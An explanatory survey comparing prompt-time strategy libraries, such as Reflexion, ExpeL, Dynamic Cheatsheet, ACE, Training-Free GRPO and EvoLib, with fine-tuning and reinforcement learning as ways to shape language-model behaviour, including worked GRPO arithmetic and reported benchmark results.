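# Prompt-time strategy libraries versus weight updates for shaping the behaviour of language models

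## Two places to store a learned behaviour

Developers can change how a language model behaves by training it further, which alters the numbers inside it, or by giving it written guidance to read whenever it works, which leaves those numbers unchanged. A *strategy library* is an organised store of such guidance. It holds lessons in ordinary language, drawn from the model's own past attempts, and software copies them into the prompt when they seem relevant. Researchers also call it a playbook, an experience library or a memory bank. Either method can teach the same lesson, but they store it in different places, which affects what it costs, when it applies and whether anyone can read or remove it.

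### Weights, tokens and context

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens picked.

The model's *weights* and its *context* determine the probabilities. The weights are numbers (billions of them in a large model) that are set during training and stay fixed in ordinary use. The context is all the text the model reads for one answer. It commonly opens with a *system prompt*, which contains developer instructions that the user does not normally see. The conversation follows, along with the results of any tools the model has called, such as a database lookup.

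Language models learn from their context without any change to their weights. A model that has just read three customer complaints, each labelled with the right department, will usually sort a fourth correctly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, calls this *in-context learning* and says its simplest form is adding examples. A strategy library depends entirely on this ability, because an *entry*, or stored lesson, has an effect only if the model acts on text it has just read.

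In symbols, a model's behaviour is a probability distribution over outputs:

π_θ(y | x, c)

Here y is the output, x the request in hand, θ the weights and c the rest of the context. Lambert writes π_θ(y | x) and lets x cover the whole prompt; splitting off c separates what the user asks from what the developer adds. *Fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model, replaces θ with some new θ′. A strategy library leaves θ alone (hence the term *frozen model*) and changes c. Let M be the library, s the system prompt and R the *retrieval* step that chooses entries for the request. Then, leaving aside earlier conversation and tool results,

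c = (s, R(M, x))

and an edit to M can change c for any later request. The weights take part in every answer the model gives. An entry takes part only when R selects it and software places it in the prompt, a step known as *injection*.

The line between θ and c is less clear for some related methods. A *soft prompt*, for instance, takes the place of words at the start of the context but consists of numbers tuned by training, so *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes it with the weights. The survey describes three layers where a system can store what it learns. Weights take the most effort to write and give the most stable recall. External memory is easy to write and inspect, but works only through retrieval. The context window, the limited stretch of text a model can read at once, is the quickest to reach and the most volatile. A strategy library stores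 its entries in external memory and applies them through the context. This ordering of the layers is a trend that Hou and colleagues see across many systems, not a measurement, and a particular library may well depart from it.

### One lesson by both routes

The following example and its numbers are invented. An online shop accepts returns for 30 days. A customer asks its customer-service agent, a language model that can also operate the shop's software, to refund a kettle. The agent promises a refund and only then opens the order, which shows that she bought the kettle 47 days ago. The shop reviews past conversations and finds that in about one in four such cases, the agent checks the date before promising anything.

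To teach the lesson in text, the shop's software gives the transcript to a language model, perhaps the same one, asks what went wrong, and stores the reply as an entry: "Before promising a refund, look up the purchase date and compare it with the refund period." The next time a customer mentions a refund, retrieval finds the entry and injection adds it to the context c. The weights don't change, but c is one sentence longer, and the probability that the agent starts with a lookup rises from 0.25 to, say, 0.9. If the entry is missing, the probability falls back to 0.25.

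To teach it by imitation, the shop gathers a few hundred conversations in which someone checked the date first, and trains the model on them. Training adjusts θ to reduce

L(θ) = −Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, c, y₍before t₎)

which is small when the model gives high probability to each token yₜ of the good answer, given the tokens before it. As Lambert explains, this is the same loss that trainers use when they first build a model, except that they mask out the prompt, so that the model learns to produce the answers and not the customers' questions. The shop can let training move every weight, or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original ones in place. Hou and colleagues report that full fine-tuning is often costly for large models and liable to disturb what they could do before, which is why many methods restrict the update. In both cases the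 lesson ends up in θ.

Reinforcement learning needs no good answers to copy, only a way to score attempts. The agent makes several *rollouts*, which are complete attempts at the same task, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematics, introduced a widely used version called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network, typically of comparable size, to predict how much reward to expect, and measures each attempt against the prediction. GRPO drops that network and measures the attempts against one another. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of rollout i is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

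Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose the shop's grader scores a conversation 1 if the lookup comes before any promise, and 0 otherwise. Four rollouts on the kettle message score 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The careful rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each careless one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training shifts θ to make the tokens of the careful rollout more likely and those of the other three less likely. To limit the shift, the objective stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved a set proportion away from its old value, and a penalty keeps the model near a reference copy of itself. Real runs use larger groups and many tasks. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs for each question, from a pool of about 144,000 questions.

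When the grader scores only the outcome, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. The friendly greeting in the careful conversation gets +1.73, just as the lookup does, and it takes many groups to distinguish the lookup as the part that matters. The written entry identifies the lookup directly, provided its writer read the transcript correctly.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a success more weight when it is rare within its group. With two careful rollouts out of four, the advantages would be +1 and −1, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 in the kettle case. Lambert describes this as a bias towards tasks on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which would give +0.75 and −0.25 in the kettle case, but it gives less weight to hard tasks that the model solves only occasionally. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the way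 the deviation is computed also matters, since dividing by G − 1 instead of G changes +1.73 and −0.58 to +1.5 and −0.5. If all four rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations put a small floor under the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) GRPO therefore has nothing to reinforce if the agent never checks the date, though a reader of the same four transcripts could still write down what was missing.

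*Context distillation* combines the two approaches by training a model to behave as if a piece of text were in its prompt.

### From Reflexion to Dynamic Cheatsheet

Strategy libraries grew out of work in 2023 on agents that write notes about their own mistakes. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the work among an Actor, which attempts a task, an Evaluator, which scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model, which uses the score and the transcript to write a short reflection on what to do differently. The Actor reads this reflection before retrying the same task. The agent's memory usually holds one to three reflections. *Reflexion* defines the agent's policy as its memory together with its weights, which is much the same pairing as c and θ.

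In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, an agent that wrote reflections on its earlier attempts completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials, while the same agent without reflections stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. On HotpotQA, a test of questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages, adding a written reflection improved results by 8 percentage points over showing the agent only its latest attempt. However, the agent had help on HotpotQA from a grader, which checked its answer against the correct one between trials and reported success or failure. The agent also did not carry its reflections over from one task to the next.

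ExpeL, which first circulated later in 2023, made the lessons outlive the task. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *ExpeL*, let an agent practise on a set of training tasks, using Reflexion to retry the ones it failed, and kept all the attempts in a pool. A language model then went through the pool, comparing failed and successful attempts at the same task and looking for patterns across successes at different tasks. From these it built a list of insights by means of four operations:

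- ADD puts a new insight on the list with an importance count of two.
- EDIT rewrites an existing insight and raises its count by one.
- UPVOTE raises the count by one without changing the wording.
- DOWNVOTE lowers it by one, and an insight whose count reaches zero leaves the list.

The voting helps remove lessons drawn from lucky successes. In the invented shop, an instruction to apologise twice before every refund might be added to the list after one happy customer, but two downvotes would remove it if it received no upvotes in between.

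At test time, the ExpeL agent had one attempt at each new task. Its prompt contained the full list of insights and the stored successful attempts most similar to the task. One insight was to consider an item's nature and typical use when searching for it, after which the agent looked for a pan on the stove burners instead of in the drawers. Compared with ReAct, the same kind of agent without a library, ExpeL raised success from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA and from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld. Part of the gain came from having GPT-4 write the insights for the weaker GPT-3.5 to act on. When GPT-3.5 also wrote the insights, HotpotQA success was only 32%. When Reflexion's notes were added to the material for the insights, HotpotQA success was lower, at 29%. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because some of the notes contained invented claims.

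Dynamic Cheatsheet removed the separate practice phase. In the system that Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) describe in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, the model works through a stream of problems and revises its library as it goes, with nobody supplying correct answers. For the i-th problem xᵢ and the current library Mᵢ, a generator and a curator take turns:

ỹᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)

Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, ỹᵢ)

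The generator proposes a solution ỹᵢ. The curator, which can be the same model with different instructions, judges whether the solution looks right and stores what seems reusable. It also corrects or drops older entries and keeps the library compact. A second version retrieves the three most similar earlier problems with their solutions and updates the library before answering. The system stores strategies, solution sketches and snippets of code, a broader range than ExpeL's insights.

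The most striking result came from stored code. In the Game of 24, where a player must combine four numbers into an expression worth 24, GPT-4o went from 10% to 99% once it had stored a short program that tries every combination. With the same instructions but an empty library it reached 19%, so the stored material accounts for nearly all of the gain. This is close to the best case for any library, because one program solves every puzzle in the set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept solving the puzzles without code and went from 12% to 14%. Smaller models generally gained little because they produced too few correct solutions to store and filled their libraries with flawed ones. All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, but the method would still depend on a newer model's own judgement, because the curator has no answer key. Dynamic Cheatsheet inspired ACE, the itemised playbook that Zhang,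 Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Agentic Context Engineering*.

### Other text that reaches the prompt

Learned strategies share the context with several kinds of text that do related jobs.

| Kind of text | Where it comes from | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Learned strategy | Lessons from the model's past attempts | "Look up the purchase date before promising a refund" |
| Retrieved document | A collection of reference material | The returns policy, which gives the period as 30 days |
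| Worked example | The record of one past case | A full transcript of a refund request that went well |
| Written instruction | A person who knows the job | A manager's rule in the system prompt about checking orders |

All of them arrive as tokens in c, but they differ in origin and content. Document retrieval supplies facts, whereas a strategy describes how to proceed, and the two become outdated at different times. If the shop shortens its refund period to 14 days, someone must replace the policy page, but the entry about checking the date can stay as it is.

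Worked examples are harder to separate from strategies, because several systems store both. ExpeL tested each alone and found that the better one depended on the task. On HotpotQA, the agent answered 36% of questions correctly with only strategies, which the paper calls insights, and 31% with only retrieved past successes. On ALFWorld, it succeeded on 50% of tasks with insights and 55% with past successes. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that answering varied questions calls for general guidance, while household tasks like ALFWorld's depend on specific sequences of actions that an agent can copy. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site that calls for both, the two methods performed almost equally, at 37% and 38%.

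Zhao and colleagues also studied their agent's mistakes and wrote a set of insights by hand. The agent's success rate on HotpotQA was 32% with these insights and 39% with the ones GPT-4 had learned. This shows that a model's lessons can beat those of people who have looked closely at the same failures. But the comparison covers only one group's hand-written list and one benchmark, so it is weak evidence that learned text is better in general.

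### The Agent Skills format

Deployed products commonly store text of this sort in a format called Agent Skills, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, developed and released as an open standard. A skill is a folder. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires the folder to contain a file named SKILL.md, with metadata at the top and instructions below, and allows it to include scripts, reference documents and templates. The shop might have a folder called "refunds", with a SKILL.md that sets out the steps for handling a request and a script that counts the days since purchase.

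Agents load a skill in stages, according to the Agent Skills overview. At startup the agent reads only each skill's name and description, which Anthropic's implementation places in the system prompt. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full SKILL.md into its context and follows the instructions, running scripts or opening further files if it needs them. Loading in stages saves a lot of space in the context. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) found a median SKILL.md length of 1,114 tokens among skills kept for personal use and 1,678 among those in central collections. A hundred files of the shorter length would fill about 111,000 tokens if the agent loaded them all.

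The model itself performs the retrieval step R, in the notation above, by comparing the task with the skill descriptions and deciding which skills to open. *GitSkills* (2026) points out that no compiler or other automatic check confirms this choice. If a skill called "refunds" has a vague description, the agent may promise a refund on a 47-day-old kettle without opening the skill.

The format has spread quickly. In *Agent Skills*, a post of 22 October 2026 for the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the standard, Jones reports that more than 70 agent platforms support it and that the registry skills.sh has listed over a million skills in seven months, with nearly 280 million installations. Jones is an officer of the foundation, and installing a skill is not the same as using it. In a separate count that also suggests wide adoption, *GitSkills* collected 3,797,117 SKILL.md files from 282,200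 public code repositories in July 2026, though about half were copies and only 1,877,981 had distinct contents.

These figures count skill files, but much of the files' content is not learned in the sense of ExpeL or Dynamic Cheatsheet. "The expertise in a skill comes from people," Jones writes, and the examples in the post support this. At the company Brainlabs, employees submit skills for human review before their agents receive them. According to Anthropic, non-developers wrote some of the most popular skills on skills.sh. The format requires only a name and a description as metadata and does not restrict the body of the file, so a skill need not identify its author or the evidence behind its instructions. Hong (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, found that over 99% of real SKILL.md files break at least one published authoring guideline, which may reflect the number of guidelines (Hong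 gathered them from 29 sources) as much as the quality of the files.

When reviewers at BetterFutureLabs, another of Jones's examples, catch a recurring problem that the team's code-review skill missed, they update the skill and send the new version to everyone. As in a strategy library, the lesson comes from the agent's failures, but people notice them and write the entry. Research has begun to test these sources of skills separately. SkillsBench, one of the benchmarks that *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) reviews, runs agents without skills, with curated skills and with model-generated skills.

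## The case for keeping learned strategies in text

*Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025), a post by the company Letta, argues that an agent should learn from experience mainly by updating the text it reads, with changes to its weights in a supporting role. Letta has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells software for agents with lasting memory, including Letta Code, an agent that revises its own memory as it works.

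### Letta's argument

Letta treats an agent as a pair, the weights θ and the context c, and points out that two copies of one model can behave as different agents if they read different contexts. Over months of use, an agent meets a long series of tasks, and its developers want to keep the total loss low:

minimise Σₜ Lₜ(θₜ, cₜ)

Lₜ measures how badly the agent does on task t with the weights and context it has at that point. Most research on continual learning, which aims to let models keep learning after release, updates the weights θ from one task to the next. Letta proposes updating the context c instead. One reason is that the tasks may continue after the developer switches to a newer model. The developer can then carry over the stored text, but not what training added to the old weights.

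People can also read the text, so they can check a lesson before relying on it. They can delete a lesson, compare two versions of a library or restore an earlier one. If the entry about purchase dates made the shop's agent ask every customer too many questions, an engineer could remove that sentence without changing the other lessons. Letta accepts that developers could in theory save old weights too, but considers it impractical to save a full copy of a large model for every update. This objection is weaker for LoRA, because developers need to save only the small set of added numbers.

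The post lists several practical obstacles to training a model after release. Training depends on careful data selection and human evaluation, which nobody can repeat each time an agent needs to learn something. A company with millions of users must either maintain a separate model for each or mix their private experience in shared weights, where one user's data might leak to another. Letta names only one product that keeps learning in its weights, the code-completion model in the programming tool Cursor. All users share that model, and it handles only short completions. Letta also objects that reinforcement learning typically reduces a whole rollout to one number, while a written lesson can explain what went wrong.

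Letta does not recommend saving everything. Context windows are finite, models reason less well as they fill up, and a model reading a raw log has to work out the lesson again each time. Someone or something has to turn experience into good entries, and by June 2026 the company had concluded that general-purpose models do this badly. According to Letta's *Memory Models: Towards Agents That Learn* (2026), the memories they write become generic after repeated refinement or stay too specific to reuse, and do not reliably change an agent's behaviour in later sessions. Letta proposes a separate memory model, which would be trained by reinforcement learning to write text that helps an agent with future tasks. The lessons would still be text that any model could read, but the skill of writing them would be stored in the memory model's weights. This is a considerable concession for a company that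 wants learning to happen in text, though the December post had already predicted that developers would eventually train some stored memories into the weights.

### Objections to fine-tuning

Zhang, Hu and colleagues, who designed the ACE playbook, share most of Letta's reasons and add a legal one. Privacy law can require a company to erase a person's data, and an expert may find that a stored rule is out of date. In either case someone can delete the relevant text, but researchers are still working out how to make a trained model forget something specific.

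Cai, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, object to fine-tuning on four grounds:

- It takes a lot of computation, and the resulting model then needs its own servers even if few people use it.
- A model trained for one kind of task often does worse on others, so a company may need several.
- Specialised fields rarely have enough good training data, and a model trained on a small sample tends to overfit, which means it learns the peculiarities of the examples.
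- Cost pushes developers towards training models with fewer than 32 billion weights, when a much larger model that they leave untrained might do better.

The fourth point is a good argument for someone on a fixed budget, but it does not show that a given model learns more from text than from training, because it compares a large model that reads lessons with a small one that undergoes training. Cai and colleagues, mainly at Tencent, make this kind of comparison when they report that spending about $18 on learning in text beat training runs costing $10,000 or more.

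### Brevity bias and context collapse

A text library can hold what an agent learns only if it keeps its detail as it grows. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe two ways earlier methods lost that detail.

They call the first *brevity bias*. Many systems improve a prompt by asking a model to rewrite it repeatedly, and the rewrites tend towards short, general advice. In one study they cite, repeatedly rewriting prompts for software tests kept producing near-identical instructions such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". Like "Handle refund requests carefully" in the shop example, that instruction is unobjectionable but gives a competent model almost no useful information.

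Their main example of a method that favours brevity is GEPA, which generates variants of a single prompt, tests them and keeps the best. The GEPA prompt they print for one benchmark is quite specific, sometimes too specific. It includes an instruction to label payment requests "I paid for cable bill", which seems to come from one practice task. But it covers only six kinds of task, with a paragraph on each. A short prompt can therefore lose useful lessons without becoming vague.

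*Context collapse* is more sudden. In Dynamic Cheatsheet, the curator rewrites the whole library at every step, so anything it leaves out is lost. As the library grows, the curator becomes more likely to summarise it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues observed this on AppWorld, a benchmark where an agent writes code to operate simulated versions of apps such as Spotify and Venmo. At step 60, the library held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. One step later, the library held 122 tokens and accuracy was 57.1%, lower than the 63.7% the agent scored with no library.

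This single case does not establish how often libraries collapse, but it shows that one bad rewrite can destroy the product of 60 steps. The full library added only 3 percentage points before the collapse, so the agent had little benefit to lose.

### How ACE writes a library

ACE (Agentic Context Engineering) prevents collapse by never asking a model to rewrite the whole library. The library, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues call a playbook, is a list of separate entries. Each has an identifier and two counters, which record how often the entry has helped and how often it has done harm. In the paper's prompts an entry begins like this:

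[ctx-00263] helpful=1 harmful=0 ::

The text of the lesson follows. Three roles, which the same model can play with different instructions, produce new entries.

1. **The Generator** attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt. In the AppWorld version, software inserts the entire playbook, so there is no retrieval step to go wrong.
2. **The Reflector** reads the transcript, the results of any tests and, if available, a correct solution. It identifies the error and its cause, explains what the agent should have done and states the lesson to remember. It also labels the entries the Generator used as helpful, harmful or neutral. The Reflector can refine its analysis over several rounds, up to five in the main experiments.
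3. **The Curator** compares the Reflector's lesson with the current playbook and writes only what is missing.

Ordinary code then gives each new entry an identifier, appends it to the list and updates the counters on the old ones. In symbols,

Mᵢ₊₁ = Merge(Mᵢ, Δᵢ)

where Mᵢ is the playbook before the update and Δᵢ is the Curator's small set of additions. The Curator might write a poor Δᵢ, but it cannot accidentally shorten Mᵢ.

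The prompts include an example of the process. A user asks how much money they have sent to their roommates since January. The agent searches the descriptions of Venmo payments for words such as "rent" and "utilities", and arrives at $79 when the correct total is $1,068. The Reflector concludes that the agent should have identified the roommates from the phone's contact list. The Curator then adds a rule to look up relationships in the Phone app and never to guess them from payment descriptions. The rule specifies which app to open but leaves out the names and sums in this task, so it applies to any later task that involves roommates.

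A list that only grows would eventually fill the context window, so ACE merges near-duplicate entries. It finds them by comparing their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. ACE can merge entries after every addition or wait until the playbook reaches a size limit, when it also prunes old or unhelpful entries.

ACE's published Curator prompts offer only one operation, ADD. The Curator cannot reword a rule that turns out to be partly wrong, whereas ExpeL's model could edit an insight or vote it down. The Curator can add a second rule that qualifies the first, but both then stay in the prompt unless the software removes one based on the counters or the duplicate check. This protects good entries but keeps some bad ones longer.

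### Results on AppWorld

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested ACE with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, in all three roles, so the agent had no help from a stronger teacher model. AppWorld has a normal set of test tasks and a harder "challenge" set. For each set, the benchmark reports the share of tasks the agent completes and the share of scenarios (groups of related tasks) in which it completes every task. The last column averages all four scores.

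| Method | Sees correct solutions while learning | Normal tasks | Challenge tasks | Average of four scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct agent, no library | – | 63.7% | 41.5% | 42.4% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Yes | 64.3% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| GEPA | Yes | 64.9% | 46.0% | 46.4% |
| ACE, learning before the test | Yes | 76.2% | 57.3% | 59.4% |
| ACE, learning before the test | No | 75.0% | 54.4% | 57.2% |
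| Dynamic Cheatsheet, learning during the test | No | 65.5% | 52.3% | 51.9% |
| ACE, learning during the test | No | 67.9% | 61.4% | 56.1% |
| ACE, learning before and during the test | No | 69.6% | 66.0% | 59.5% |

ACE gained 17 points over the plain agent, and lost little when it had no correct solutions to learn from. AppWorld suits this kind of learning because the agent's code either runs or fails, which provides feedback. On financial questions without such feedback, ACE sometimes did worse than using no library. The paper's headline result is a 7.6-point lead over Dynamic Cheatsheet, but it uses the version of ACE in the last row, which had already learned from training tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues do not mention giving Dynamic Cheatsheet the same preparation. When both methods start from nothing, ACE leads by 4.2 points.

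Tests that removed parts of ACE showed that small updates mattered most. On the normal tasks, averaging the two measures, the plain agent scored 53.3%, ACE with full rewrites 56.9% and ACE with small updates 70.3%, so nearly four-fifths of the gain depended on making small updates instead of rewriting the whole playbook. The other parts contributed less. In the four-score average, ACE without a separate Reflector and with only one pass over the training tasks reached 55.1%. Adding the Reflector raised this to 56.8%, and repeated passes raised it to 59.4%. Differences of 2 or 3 points are hard to interpret, because ACE with the same five rounds of reflection scored 67.6% instead of 70.3% on the normal tasks in another of the paper's tests.

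The size of the benefit varies with the model. With correct solutions available, ACE added 17 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 on the normal tasks but only 6 for GPT-5.1. Results varied more in an independent test by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, which ran ACE on AppWorld with four other models, again with correct solutions. Task completion rose from 66% to 76% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 52% to 57% for GPT-5.4-Mini, but fell from 14% to 10% for GPT-5-Mini and from 68% to 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5. For every model except Qwen, at least one method that put records of past attempts straight into the prompt did better than this version of ACE. Those records are also text, so this result doesn't support training instead, but it casts doubt on the assumption that a model makes its experience more useful by turning it into lessons.

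However, the same study supports ACE's central design choice. On a stream of grid puzzles from a generator based on the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark, Zhang, Lin and colleagues changed only what GPT-5.4 could do to its library after each task. Accuracy was 43.2% when it rewrote entries in place, 50.0% when it could only add entries, and 64.0% when it could add and delete. Simply keeping the raw records gave 76.6%. Rewriting seems harmful, as the ACE paper claims, but the benefit of deletion suggests that a Curator restricted to ADD lacks a useful operation.

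Later papers that propose rival methods have criticised ACE for learning from one attempt at a time. *SAGE* (2026) calls this "myopic" because each reflection covers one error and never the pattern of failures. Its system runs code to group errors and test which kinds are unusually common. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) gives an agent many results at once and lets it write files and code as well as lessons. This method scored 75% on FiNER, a test of labelling items in financial documents, against ACE's 71%. *RIZZ* (2026) objects to the single shared playbook because a rule that helps with one family of tasks may harm another. It keeps local playbooks for separate families and adds a rule to the global playbook only if the rule has worked in several families.

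### Training-Free GRPO

Cai and colleagues address the first of these criticisms by comparing several attempts at the same task before writing anything. Their method keeps GRPO's groups of rollouts and rewards, but replaces the numerical advantage with a written explanation and the weight update with an edit to a library. The library E starts empty, and the model samples each rollout from π_θ(y | x, E), with θ fixed throughout.

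Take a geometry problem with five rollouts. The details of this example are invented, but the entry that comes out of it is from the paper. The model reduces the problem to an equation with two solutions, one of which puts the point beyond the end of the line segment it should lie on. Two rollouts notice this and answer correctly, and three choose the wrong solution. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Ordinary GRPO would give the correct rollouts an advantage of about +1.22 and the others about −0.82, and then adjust the weights. Training-Free GRPO does the following instead:

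1. The model summarises each rollout step by step. It sees the grade and the correct answer, and notes any library entries the rollout used and any point where it went wrong.
2. The model compares the five summaries and explains why some succeeded. Here, the successful rollouts checked that the point was on the segment. From this it proposes a change to the library, which Cai and colleagues call a *semantic advantage*.
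3. Once it has done this for every problem in the batch, the model reads all the proposals together and revises the library. It can add an entry, delete one, modify one or keep the library as it is. The published prompt for this step also lets it merge similar entries.

The lesson from this example is the first entry in the paper's mathematics library. For geometry problems with intersections, it reads: "validate solutions lie within bounded regions or segments, not on extensions". On the next pass through the problems, the prompts for all five rollouts include this entry. In the main mathematics experiment, the model made three passes over 100 problems and treated each pass as one batch, so it revised the library only three times. ACE, by contrast, revises its playbook after every attempt.

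The prompt limits entries to 32 words and calls for general strategies instead of specific calculations. This is much closer to the brevity Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn about than to their long playbooks, although several published entries are well over the limit.

Cai and colleagues follow GRPO in skipping any group in which every rollout gets the same reward. This restriction is unnecessary when learned strategies are kept in text, because the model has the correct answer and could work out why all five attempts failed.

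They illustrate the finished library with a problem about two rectangles, ABCD and EFGH. The points D, E, C and F lie on a line in that order, and A, D, H and G lie on a circle. With BC = 16, AB = 107, FG = 17 and EF = 184, the task is to find the length CE. Using the library, the agent derived

x² − 398x + 30576 = 0

for x = CE, which gives 104 or 294. Since E lies between D and C, which are 107 apart, the agent cited the entry about segments, rejected 294 and answered 104, which is correct. Without the library it had answered about 106.9.

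The entry clearly helped with the extra solution, but it doesn't explain why the two answers differ. The agent without the library went wrong by drawing both rectangles on the same side of the line. The value 106.9 also lies between 0 and 107, and it satisfies every length and the circle condition in the problem as worded. The expected answer requires rectangles on opposite sides, and none of the four entries shown with the case mentions sides. Cai and colleagues credit an entry about points on extended lines, but that seems unlikely to explain the difference. There was only one run with the library and one without, so the agent may simply have drawn the figure differently the second time.

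Controlled comparisons are better evidence that the method works. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the model scored 67.9% without a library and 67.3% with advice it had written without attempting any problems. Lessons from one attempt per problem raised the score to 69.3%, and lessons from comparing five attempts per problem raised it to 73.3%. The model evidently could not have written this advice without making and comparing the attempts.

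### EvoLib

ACE and Training-Free GRPO both work best when the model gets outside feedback on whether it succeeded. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (Xu, Sordoni and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoLib, a Microsoft Research system that learns only from the model's own assessment of its work. For programming tasks, the model writes tests and counts how many its solution passes. For mathematics, it samples many answers and treats the most common one as correct. For tasks with many steps, it estimates how many of the intermediate goals it has reached.

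EvoLib stores *skills*, which are reusable procedures such as a function or a sequence of actions, and *insights*, which are written lessons about mistakes. Before each attempt, the software discards entries that have too little in common with the task. It then randomly selects up to ten of each kind, favouring those it rates as better, so the method depends heavily on how it rates them.

The system gives credit in two ways. *Information gain* applies to new skills, and asks whether the solutions that contained the skill were better than average:

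IG = log(mean score of solutions containing the skill) − log(mean score of all solutions)

*Future information gain* applies to every entry the model has used, and asks whether solutions were better with the entry in the prompt than without it:

Future IG = log(mean score with the entry) − log(mean score without it)

The weight of a skill is its highest information gain on any task plus its average future information gain. For an insight, the weight is only the average future information gain.

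In an invented example, three solutions to a programming task score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and EvoLib extracts a new skill from the first. The average is 0.6, so the skill's information gain is log(0.9 / 0.6) ≈ 0.41. On a later task, solutions written with the skill in the prompt average 0.8 and those without it 0.5, for a future gain of log(0.8 / 0.5) ≈ 0.47. On another task, solutions average 0.4 with the skill and 0.5 without it, for a future gain of −0.22. The skill's weight is its information gain plus the average of its future gains, or 0.41 + (0.47 − 0.22) / 2 ≈ 0.53. Like GRPO's advantage, each gain compares attempts at the same task, but the credit goes to one stored lesson instead of to every token of a rollout. If the skill keeps lowering scores, its weight falls and the model sees it less often, so EvoLib does not need to delete it.

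EvoLib also uses a model to merge entries. This carries some of the danger that ACE avoids, but the model only combines a new entry with the most similar old one, and only if it judges that they serve the same purpose. In one of the paper's examples, an old function that checked whether a table had enough columns was merged with a new one that checked whether certain columns had enough distinct values, producing a function that does both. In another, merging added a concrete case to a warning that some calculations can return an invalid result. Merging kept the library below 2,000 entries after 5,000 rounds on one programming benchmark, compared with more than 4,000 without it, and success rates fell when Xu and colleagues turned it off.

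The EvoLib paper compares EvoLib with other methods using the same amount of computation, with OpenAI's GPT-4o for BigCodeBench and o4-mini for the other benchmarks. Some of these methods have no memory and put more effort into each problem. *Best-of-N*, for example, generates many solutions and submits the one the model rates highest. Others, such as Dynamic Cheatsheet and ReasoningBank, carry experience between problems. ReasoningBank stores strategies from attempts the model has judged itself.

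| Benchmark | Model alone | Best method without memory | Best other method with memory | EvoLib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 57.0% | 74.2% | 66.7% | 77.4% |
| BigCodeBench Hard (programming) | 29.7% | 37.2% | 35.8% | 40.8% |
| LiveCodeBench Hard (programming) | 58.8% | 70.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 53.3% | – | 56.7% | 57.4% |
| PDDL (planning) | 62.8% | – | 65.0% | 72.8% |

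EvoLib came first or tied for first on every benchmark. On the first three, though, methods without a library achieved most of its gain over the model alone. In mathematics, EvoLib gained 20.4 points, while Best-of-N gained 17.2 by trying repeatedly. On LiveCodeBench, a method that combines and refines several solutions to each problem did exactly as well as EvoLib. On all three, EvoLib also returned to the same problems many times and kept its best solution to each, so part of its gain comes from repeated attempts.

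The last two benchmarks are a cleaner test of learning, because the agent encountered each task only once. EvoLib was well ahead on PDDL and barely ahead on ScienceWorld. How well the model judged its own solutions may explain the difference, since all the solutions it accepted on PDDL were correct, but only 30% of those it accepted on ScienceWorld were. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best where checking a solution is easier than finding one, and suggest that other tasks may need a stronger outside judge.

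Their results also seem to conflict with the finding that raw records often beat written lessons. In the EvoLib experiments, a system that retrieved records of past attempts did worse than the model alone on four of the five benchmarks, with a success rate of only 39.4% on PDDL. This is probably because the two studies stored different records. Zhang, Lin and colleagues chose experience they knew to be useful, such as expert demonstrations and problems the model had already solved, whereas the agent in the EvoLib experiments had to learn from its own unverified attempts. A model can easily copy a good example, but a record of a failed attempt is of little use until someone works out what went wrong.

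## The case for changing the weights

ACE, Training-Free GRPO and EvoLib all improve the text a model is given without changing its weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a paper led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, compared eight ways of updating a model, including ACE and GEPA. It concluded that "prompt-based methods alone are insufficient across most regimes, calling for actual learning". Most of the experiments used one fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, and no training method was best in every setting, so the conclusion needs support from other evidence.

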